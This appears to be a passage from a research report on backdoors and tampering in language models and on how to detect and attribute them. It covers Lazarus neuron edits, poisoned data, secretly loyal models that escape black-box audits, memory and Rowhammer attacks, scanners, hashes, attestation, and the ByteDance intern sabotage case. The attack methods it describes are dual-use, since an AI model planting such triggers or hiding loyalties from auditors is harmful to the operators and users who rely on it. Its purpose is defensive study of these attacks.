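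These rates come mostly from recorded sessions, in which the researchers gave the model a transcript and checked what it predicted at each point instead of letting an agent act freely. They say that tests with free-running agents would help establish whether the results extend to complete attacks. There is at least one live demonstration, described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. An agent with ten edited neurons works normally on a server repair for three turns, then, after an ordinary error message, has the terminal download and run an outside program.

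The command never appeared in the recorded sessions without a trigger, of which one test had 2,169. By the same arithmetic as for blind testing, zero events in 2,169 trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only accidental firing rates above about 0.14%. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day could have nearly 14,000 accidental firings daily, and users would surely report some of them, which could expose the edit. The true rate may be far lower, but an experiment of this size cannot show it.

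Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the clean model solved 61.7% at the first attempt, and the edited ones solved 57.5% and 60.4%. The clean and edited models scored almost the same on the 2026 problems. With 88 tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of four could easily arise by chance, so a drop of that size would give an operator no good reason to suspect tampering.

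The attacker needs to know something about the target, because an agent's software carries out a command only if the model writes it in the format the software expects, and formats differ between products. Zeng and colleagues trained a single Qwen edit on 15 formats, this time with a command to delete a decoy folder. The edit worked in 75% of triggered sessions with one agent program and 26% with another. The training had included sessions from both. It worked in 40% with a third program, whose format the training had left out. An attacker can therefore use one edit against several products, with some loss of reliability. If investigators recover an edit that fits one uncommon product exactly, they have some evidence about the intended victim, and perhaps about who knew that the victim used that product.

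The skill required for such attacks is falling. Zeng and colleagues report that Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for ways to backdoor a model without retraining. They say that the agent, running the Opus 4.5 model, discovered the core of the technique autonomously in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising and testing it. The technique also takes little computing power, because the attacker does not need to train a model. Investigators therefore have less reason to infer that a technically sophisticated change to the weights must be the work of a well-funded state.

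Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, and some of the reaction was sceptical for that reason. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, calls preparation sensible but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He describes the sleeper-agent label as a "cinematic wardrobe" for a supply-chain attack. He also objects that Microsoft recommends AI agents as auditors without giving operational detection rates or costs. The paper gives laboratory detection rates, but only for the kind of edit it studied, so they do not answer his point about attackers who design around the scanner. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel is more worried. She agrees that hidden functions are an old security problem, but thinks they matter much more once an AI system can execute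 commands and reach critical infrastructure.

Kirkwood is right about the label. Someone with write access to the weights could already replace the entire model with a poisoned one, and Lazarus does not make write access easier to get. With Lazarus, the attacker no longer has to train that replacement, and the rest of the model's behaviour barely changes, so colleagues and customers have less reason to look. But editing even a few neurons changes the file, so an operator who has a trusted hash from before the edit can detect the change by comparing it with the deployed file's hash.

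### Changing the model in memory

A hash check on a stored file can miss a change to the running model. When a service starts, its software copies the weights from storage into the memory that the processors use. If someone alters that copy, the model's answers change but the file and its hash do not.

Restarting the service would normally reload the clean file, which fixes the problem but destroys the best evidence of it. An operator who suspects this kind of change should save the contents of memory before anyone restarts the machine, though most people who have to fix a misbehaving service would instinctively restart it first. Checking the file is a separate task from checking the running machine. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about what software a machine is running, is part of checking the running machine.

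Eclypsium, a hardware-security firm in Portland, demonstrated such an attack in October 2026. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries CNN's account, reports that the researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights while they were in use and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

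The attack goes through separate computers inside a server. The data processing unit (DPU) is a computer on a chip that helps run the data centre, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach one of these, and the operator must have left certain security settings disabled. From the DPU, the attacker can read and modify code and data in the server's memory. According to Eclypsium, the change takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

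Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about. A spokesperson added that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium does not dispute that protections exist, but says their effect depends on how operators configure and use them, and that the problem is not unique to Nvidia. These positions are compatible, and neither settles the more important question of how many operators leave the relevant settings off. Eclypsium considers China, Russia and the United States capable of a targeted attack by this method, but does not report that any of them has tried one.

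The two examples are worrying because the altered answers sound ordinary. An intelligence analyst who received an inflated estimate of the risk of war might mistake it for the output of an unaltered model. But two examples don't show how often such alterations succeed. Changing a model's answers on one subject without affecting its other behaviour is hard, and careless changes could cause errors elsewhere that lead someone to investigate.

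Changing a model in one machine's memory is also less effective against a large service. Such a service runs copies of the same model on many machines, and the change affects only the requests that reach the altered one. If 1,000 identical machines share the traffic equally, about one request in a thousand goes to the altered model. The same attack on an organisation with a single server would affect every request. A large operator can find the altered machine by putting the same question to each machine and comparing the answers, provided that the question triggers the altered behaviour.

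Attackers can also corrupt memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges, packed so closely that accessing one row very frequently can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025 a University of Toronto team extended Rowhammer to the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and used the flipped bits to severely reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models. In their attack, GPUHammer, the attacker runs a program on the same GPU as the victim, as might happen when a cloud provider lets customers share one. The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits.

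Even in a model with billions of weights, one flipped bit can do serious damage, depending on which bit it is. Computers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. In one common format, flipping the last digit bit changes a weight by at most about 0.1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else in its layer and make the model's output useless.

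Induced bit errors suit sabotage much better than subversion because the attacker can flip only those bits that happen to be physically vulnerable and cannot write in a value of their choice. Memory also fails from natural causes, so an operator could easily blame a faulty chip, which a saboteur might welcome. An investigator who found a single huge weight in memory would have to rule out an accident before looking for a culprit.

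Later work may partly overcome this limitation. Megaobzor's *В видеокартах NVIDIA обнаружили серьёзную уязвимость*, an article on a Russian technology site, describes two Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia cards, GDDRHammer and GeForge, from independent research groups. The attacks corrupt the tables that the GPU uses to keep track of memory, rather than damaging a model directly. The attacker can then read and write the host computer's memory at will, so a few crude errors can lead to the precise control that Eclypsium got through the DPU. The groups tested 25 cards and found only some of them vulnerable, with 1,171 flipped bits on one consumer card and 202 on a professional one. The tests concern GDDR6, the memory in many graphics and workstation cards. The accelerators that run the largest models mostly use a different type, so the result may not apply to them.

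### From the laboratory to a guarded developer

The table sets out what each experiment assumed and achieved. Precision is how closely the attacker could choose what the altered model would do.

| Layer | Access needed | Precision of control | Demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data (Souly and colleagues) | Getting about 250 documents into the training set | A trigger with a simple response, such as gibberish | Models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch |
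| Fine-tuning data (Souly and colleagues) | Adding examples to a mostly private dataset | A trigger that switches off refusals | An 8-billion-weight open model and GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Stored weights (Zeng and colleagues) | Writing to the checkpoint before deployment | An exact short command | Three open models of 8 to 31 billion weights, mostly on recorded sessions |
| Running memory, through management hardware (Eclypsium) | Network access to a DPU or BMC, with some protections off | Changed answers on chosen subjects | Demonstrations on one Nvidia platform |
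| Running memory, through bit errors (GPUHammer) | Running a program on the same GPU | Very low, mainly loss of accuracy | Image-recognition models on a graphics processor |

Attackers with deeper access generally have more control over the change they make, though GPUHammer is an exception. An outsider who can only publish text can try to teach the model a simple response but can't be sure it will learn it, while an insider who can write to the weights can choose the exact words of a command. This should affect how investigators initially rank suspects, because a precise, tailored change suggests someone who could write to the weights or the machine's memory, while a crude one doesn't narrow the list.

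None of these experiments attacked a leading developer's production system, and each tested one or two steps of a longer operation. To backdoor the main model of a well-guarded company through its weights, an intruder would have to enter the network, gain permission to write to the right storage, and pick a checkpoint that the company will actually release. The edit would have to survive any further training, and the changed file would have to get through the release process. The trigger would then have to reach an agent with enough permissions to do damage, without anyone noticing the command. If, purely for illustration, there were six such steps and a skilled team had an 80% chance of completing each, the whole operation would succeed about 26% of the time. Lazarus provides good evidence on perhaps two of those steps, but very little on the intrusion itself, where a guarded developer has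 concentrated its defences.

Model size is another gap in the evidence, though perhaps a smaller one. Researchers cannot retrain a frontier model from scratch to test whether 250 documents would be enough, so the claim that the number stays constant beyond 13 billion weights is an extrapolation. Lazarus targets models in which every neuron in a layer is available for every token, but many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. This difference probably does not rule out a similar attack, because Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *BadMoE*, that planted backdoors in rarely used experts.

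The layers also differ in how long a change lasts, which short laboratory experiments tend not to show. A change in memory usually disappears at the next restart. An edited checkpoint affects the products built from it, but not a successor trained from scratch. Poisoned documents can stay in a developer's archive and enter one training run after another until someone removes them. A patient state might therefore prefer data poisoning, even though it is the least precise method, since one successful placement could affect several generations of models.

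Governments and companies that download a model and run it themselves are much closer to the laboratory conditions, because an attacker may not need to break into anything. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. A ministry that installs a compressed copy of a model from an unfamiliar account has effectively given a stranger the write access that Lazarus assumes.

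## Experiments in detecting a hidden change and tracing its source

Suppose such a ministry suspects its downloaded model and calls in an investigator. The investigator must detect a change that doesn't show in ordinary use, locate it, and trace how it got there. Researchers have run many experiments on detecting hidden changes, fewer on locating them, and only a handful on tracing their source.

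### What blind audits found

In a blind audit, one team hides an objective in a model and another team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) used this design and varied how much access the auditors had. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the results: sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, but directly questioning the model had a success rate of 0% under realistic access. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features people can often name. A customer who rents a model over the internet cannot see that activity, so of these two methods the customer can use only direct questioning.

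Lamerton and Roger then ran their own audits on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model had been trained to favour one politician under conditions so narrow that an ordinary user would almost never have seen it happen. In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most one in 40 similar conversations that did not meet them, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

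The auditors saw only the models' answers. At each of five levels of knowledge, they tried five techniques, with ten prompts per technique and three answers to each prompt. The techniques included asking directly about the loyalty, writing the opening words of the model's reply, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model questions another, to run 20 conversations per model at each level.

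| What the auditor knew | Hand-written prompts | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% of answers revealed the loyalty | No sign of it |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No sign of it |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | No sign of it |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0 to 17%, depending on model and technique | Little difference from untouched models |
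| The politician and the condition | 18% for the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations |

Zero out of 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so a single zero is weak evidence. But every technique scored zero on all seven models that Lamerton and Roger had trained, including variants with less poisoned data.

The 17% is more encouraging than it looks, because one revealing answer is enough to start an inquiry. If one answer in ten reveals a loyalty, 30 answers will contain at least one such answer about 96% of the time. However, in the three models whose poisoned examples Lamerton and Roger had diluted with ordinary conversations, no technique got more than one revealing answer in 30. They also checked suspicious answers against a loyalty they already knew about, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it without that knowledge.

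Automated audits can lead to false accusations. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. An auditor without a clean model for comparison would have accused the wrong one. A better check is to repeat the test with other politicians. With the hand-written prompts, the 7-billion-weight model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about the politician it was trained to serve and 4 to 8% of answers about four others.

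This makes Banerjee's proposal to test for loyalty to each plausible principal harder than it sounds. His list of principals is short, but each one must be tested under many possible conditions. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor needs 20,000 conversations, which a government could afford. With 2,000 principals, the total rises to 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger recommend starting with the combinations that are most likely given intelligence about the threat.

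The researchers also note that the loyalty activated less reliably in the automated audits than in their own test conversations. Some audits may therefore have failed to detect the loyalty because it didn't activate, and an attacker with more resources might produce one that activates more often.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each training set from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. The figure was three of five when 6.25% of the set was poisoned, and one of three at about 3%. A single correct flag can start an investigation, so this would be a useful check on a fine-tuning set.

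The monitor would be much less useful on pre-training text. In each sample, it gave its top rating to two clean conversations, or about 2% of the clean conversations. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 200 million documents in every 10 billion. If it caught the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, they would be mixed in with those false positives. Filters can also fail completely against someone who prepares the data to evade them.

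### Searching a model without a lead

The largest programme on detecting backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. NIST and other test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on the secret models, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

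The competition produced two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had reference models to learn from. In larger models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially for larger models.

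Detectors that worked well on one kind of model often failed on another. A team that could find backdoors in image classifiers needed substantial new work to find them in text models, so a detector's record on one kind is weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A detector that flags a natural trojan has found a real weakness, but the alarm doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged the model.

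The final report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. It also says that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Some outsiders thought the effort was too small. Miyazono wrote in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that TrojAI addressed "exactly the right problem" but lacked scale and close coordination with the companies building the most advanced models.

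Twelve days after the date on that report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that avoids searching all possible inputs. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that someone used to poison it, and can be induced to repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
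- An incomplete or corrupted version of the trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, selects suspicious strings, tests each one for these signs and ranks the candidates. It works without a prior guess about the hidden behaviour or further training of the model. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that customers reach only over the internet.

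According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* gives the same result for the clean models. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 21%. Screening a public library of a million models would require a much lower limit.

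The scanner does best when a trigger always produces the same response. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose triggered behaviour, writing insecure code, was more variable. Broad triggers may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to a way of talking about a subject rather than to a phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A second scoring method ranked that text second, between two texts of meaningless numbers. The text would not have triggered the backdoor, but an investigator could have learned from it which subject to explore.

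An operator can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which a simple classifier used that activity to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case, it ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time, even when the researchers had built it from general examples that did not contain the trigger. Such a classifier could stop an attack nobody had found in advance. However, the experiments used controlled models, and the classifier might fail on a different model family or against an attacker who trained a model to evade it.

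### Narrowing down when and where

Once investigators have an example of the bad behaviour, good records let them work out when it appeared. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, stores its hash and signs the record with a key kept outside the training system. The investigation could then go like this:

1. Copy the deployed model file and the contents of the machine's memory before anyone restarts it.
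2. Compute the file's hash and compare it with the signed hash from the model's release.
3. If the hashes differ, check each copy on the delivery route, from the developer's release store through any mirror to the operator's own servers. The file changed between the last copy that matches and the first that doesn't.
4. If they match, look at the software, the system prompt and the running memory. If those are clean too, the behaviour was already in the weights at release.
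5. In that case, try the triggering input on the checkpoint halfway through training, then halfway through whichever half contains the first appearance, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten tests, provided that the behaviour stays once it has appeared.
6. Subtract the weights of the last clean checkpoint from those of the first bad one, and examine what changed.

How suddenly the behaviour appears is a clue to how it was introduced. Editing a stored checkpoint produces a sudden change between one saved copy and the next, while poisoned examples scattered through the training data tend to produce a gradual one. In either case, narrowing down when the behaviour appeared makes other records easier to search. An investigator might have a year of access logs covering thousands of people, but find that only three accounts wrote to the storage in the relevant hour.

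The signature matters because anyone who can replace a model file can probably replace an unsigned hash stored next to it. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest, a document listing a model's origin, its earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning. They mention that such records could be carried by AIBOM, from the security foundation OWASP, or C2PA, a standard that began with photographs and video. A valid signature shows who signed the model and that it has not changed since, but the model may still be unsafe, because an insider with authority to approve releases can sign a backdoored one.

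Comparing weights can also help show how someone changed a model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team advises operators to compare a model with its claimed base model before deployment and at every update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to weights across most of the model, because each training example affects many of them. A Lazarus-type implant makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Editing seven neurons changes 21 such groups. If each group contains about 4,000 weights, the edit changes about 84,000 weights out of 8 billion, or about 0.001%, and leaves the rest unchanged.

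That difference shrinks when the backdoor comes from poisoned fine-tuning data. The poisoned and legitimate examples change the same weights in the same training run, so the result looks like normal fine-tuning. Investigators have to work out what the change means rather than measure its size.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested ways to identify hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the directions in which the model's internal signals changed most, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning had taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should come near the top. In 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training method, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The test was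 easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious.

For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The controls exposed some false leads. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but just as high in the controls. It had detected only that the model had learned to recognise an unusual phrase, and such a phrase might be a product code from the company's own documents. Before accusing anyone, an investigator needs to check that the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

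In these experiments, no single comparison was dependable against an attacker who expected it. Some backdoored models left almost no trace in ordinary answers or internal activity but remained visible in the weights, while others left almost no trace in the weights but were visible in answers or activity. An auditor who has the base model should therefore compare all three, which takes more work but makes a change harder to hide.

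*LLM Forensics* (2026), from researchers at Inria in Paris, looked for the internal mechanism of a backdoor that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, and activating some produced the foreign language without a trigger. An investigator who claims to have found the mechanism should therefore turn it off and on and check whether the behaviour stops and starts with it.

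### Without a trusted original

All of these comparisons need a base model that nobody has tampered with. If the only available base came from the same compromised source, it may contain the same change, and subtracting it would then remove the evidence.

A compressed copy poses a milder version of the problem. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, so the copy's hash never matches the original's. If the ministry knows which tool and settings produced the copy, it can compress the trusted original the same way and compare the results. Without those details, it is better off discarding the stranger's copy and making its own.

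Zeng and colleagues measured how much an auditor can do with the suspect file alone. They had two leading AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each audit 114 checkpoints containing Lazarus edits and 103 unedited public ones. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the suspect model for up to two hours, but they had neither the original model nor any hint about the attack.

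| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Astra found more edits than Opus but almost never gave a verdict on clean files, so it could flag edited files but not confirm that a file was clean. Opus did call files clean, but 47 of them had been edited, so it would falsely reassure customers far too often.

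Even Astra's single false alarm matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 contains an edit, and someone scans 100,000 of them. At the measured rates, Astra would flag about 73 of the 100 edited models and about 970 clean ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be right. The true false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher, since the estimate rests on one mistake in 103. Even so, investigators should compare a flagged model with the original before accusing anyone.

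The team also built a simple statistical detector from the clues the AI auditors had noticed. It caught 91% of edited checkpoints but also flagged 32% of clean ones. With added clues based on how the attack works, it still caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, or about 10%. All the edited files came from the same family, built on three base models, so these results give no reason to expect the same rates for an unfamiliar method. Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe "beyond any doubt" and that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights.

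### What attestation covers

Investigators who have verified the stored file still need to know what the machine is running. Attestation can answer part of that question remotely.

The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the processor or a separate security chip. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before handing over control, and the chip adds every hash to a record that ordinary software cannot rewrite. When a customer asks for proof of what software the machine loaded, the chip signs the record together with a random number from the customer, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signed record. The customer checks the signature and compares the record with the hashes of approved software.

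A matching record shows that the machine started with the expected software, but several things may still be wrong:

- The record includes the model's weights only if the software computes their hash on loading. Many systems could pass attestation with a replaced model.
- Someone may alter memory after the machine has made the record. Eclypsium's attack on weights in use was of this type.
- The separate management computers inside a server each need attestation of their own.
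- The approved software or weights may have contained the backdoor from the start.

The customer must also trust the chip's maker to protect its keys, and must know which hashes to expect. A government renting a model from a foreign company would need that company to publish the hashes. Even then, the government could confirm only that it was getting the version the company had approved. Attestation would detect other software that an intruder had swapped in before start-up, but not a secretly loyal model that the company had approved.

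### From behaviour back to the training data

If the change came from poisoned data, investigators next need to find the poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned examples can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. They recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Without such records, investigators may know what the model learned but have no data in which to search for the source.

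In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues showed how investigators could search for the training examples that caused a model's misbehaviour. They start with a captured example of the misbehaviour and the complete training set, and group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. They then estimate how the model would behave without each group. If removing a group does not weaken the misbehaviour, they rule out its examples. They repeat this with smaller groups until the remaining examples appear to have caused the misbehaviour.

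In tests on image recognition and malware detection, more than 98% of the examples the method blamed were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of the poisoned examples. However, the models were far smaller than today's language models. The method also assumes that the developer still has all of the training data and has not deleted any of it for legal or privacy reasons.

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to trace particular answers to training examples. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how a model's answer would change if a given training example had counted slightly more. They applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The method can connect an answer to a passage that uses different words, but it relies on approximations and takes too much computation to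 run on every document in a huge archive.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses a method that needs less computation. It finds passages in an answer that match the training text word for word, searching trillions of tokens in seconds. It works for the institute's own models because the institute has their full training data. A match shows that the text was in the data but doesn't establish that it caused the answer, and the tool will miss a document that taught the behaviour using different wording.

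Microsoft's scanner could help if a backdoored model repeats fragments of its own poisoned examples. Investigators could then search the archive for those fragments, which is much quicker than estimating the influence of every document. They would also have to check neighbouring documents, since the model may have memorised only some of those used in the campaign.

Another approach is to identify the attacker's tools. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, which aimed to recognise the software used to attack machine learning systems and falsify media. Different tools can leave different statistical patterns in the inputs they alter, so finding the same pattern in two incidents is a reason to connect them. A match does not identify who used the tool, and it is weaker evidence of a connection when the tool is public, because unrelated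 people can download it.

### What each layer leaves behind

The available evidence depends on which layer someone changed. The retention periods below are typical, but individual operators may keep records for much longer or not at all.

| Layer | Traces | How long they last | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Archived documents, collection dates, web addresses, uploaders' accounts | Archive: until the developer deletes it. Original page: until someone edits or removes it | Developer, data vendor, website host |
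| Training code | Commits (saved code changes with a name and time), reviews, records of which version ran | Commits: often years. Job records: weeks to months | Developer, code-hosting company, library maintainers |
| Stored weights | Checkpoints, hashes, signatures, storage-access logs | Released versions: years. Intermediate checkpoints: until the developer needs the space. Logs: months | Developer, model library, cloud provider |
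| Serving software and system prompt | Deployment logs, earlier prompts, users' requests and the answers | Weeks to months, less where privacy rules require deletion | Model provider, operator |
| Agent configuration and tools | Instruction files, saved notes, installed skills, command history | Until a user, an update or the agent overwrites them | Operator, user, publisher of the skill |
| Hardware and memory | Contents of memory, firmware copies, management logs, attestation records | Memory: until restart. Firmware: until the next update. Logs: days to months | Data-centre operator, cloud provider, hardware maker |

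Investigators should collect the contents of memory first and can usually leave commits until later. They can still fail if the change is discovered late. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined case, nobody notices the backdoor for nine months. A developer that deleted its access logs after 90 days would have lost the record of the intrusion about six months before the discovery, even if it still had every checkpoint.

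Who controls the evidence matters as much as how long it lasts. An administrator who changes a model may also be able to delete the log entry that records the change. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-proof logging, for example by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that the same administrator cannot alter. Such logging is less likely to expose a developer's chief executive, who may have authority over both systems. A foreign government that rents the model controls almost none of the evidence in the table except its own requests and the answers it received, so if it suspects the provider, it has to ask the provider for the rest.

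### Why the trail usually ends at an account

If an investigator finds 250 poisoned documents in the training data and discovers that three accounts posted them on 40 web pages, the websites may have the accounts' e-mail addresses, login times and network addresses. If the network addresses lead to a rented server, the hosting company may have a payment record, but it may be in a country that takes months to answer a legal request or doesn't answer at all.

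Any of these links may mislead. Someone may have hijacked the account from its real owner. The page in the archive may be a copy of one that someone posted elsewhere without AI in mind. Even if the investigator finds the person who wrote the documents, that person may be a contractor who believed the work was marketing.

Changes to code and weights are both hard to trace to one person. The author's name on a commit is text supplied by the programmer's own computer, so it proves little by itself. A signature ties the commit to a key, which someone may have stolen. A storage log may show a service account, a shared identity for automated jobs, which dozens of engineers and several AI agents can use. To identify one person, investigators have to match the log with a device, a work schedule or a door record, which they can do only if the employer kept the relevant records.

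Confirming who made a change does not show whether anyone sponsored it, since an angry engineer and a paid one can make the same edit from the same laptop. To name a responsible state, investigators need bank records, intercepted messages, witnesses or access to the sponsor's own systems.

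## Documented cases of unauthorised changes to AI systems

In July 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, linked a strange piece of code to a named person in about two days. More than two years later, he and his former colleagues still disagree about what he did. The other public cases are less well documented, and in most of them nobody outside the company concerned can check who was responsible.

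### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student interning on its commercial technology team, in August 2024. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a critical commentary on a Chinese business site, the company alleged in an internal notice in November 2024 that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

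The ByteDance intern altered training code, using access that any team member had. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, relays a more elaborate account from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, in which the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. ByteDance has not confirmed that he used this method.

The fullest account of the discovery comes from a document that former colleagues published in October 2026. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes it in detail. From May to July 2024, training jobs for Goku, a video-generation model, kept going wrong. The team reread logs, reran jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. The faults were intermittent, so a successful run after a repair did not prove that the repair had worked.

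On 30 July, while investigating another failure, team members happened to notice that someone had altered the code that feeds data to the model on one machine. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. The next day, the team found many files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. According to the document, he had been attending the meetings about the faults all along.

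ByteDance did not comment publicly until October 2024, when messages in WeChat groups claimed that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports this denial, but the headline still gives a $10 million loss as fact. Mo and Goh of Reuters report that the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in court. According to TechNode, ByteDance also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and legal experts thought the 8 million yuan roughly matched direct losses such as wasted computing power.

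According to 凤凰网, the court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg, says that Tian also forfeited all his wages. But Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

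Tian gave his version on a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader did nothing about it. He said he responded by having GPT write a program that made the intern's jobs hang or stop, but he rejected the word "poisoning". By his account, he used the program about five times in about ten days, touched nobody else's experiments and was never short of GPUs himself.

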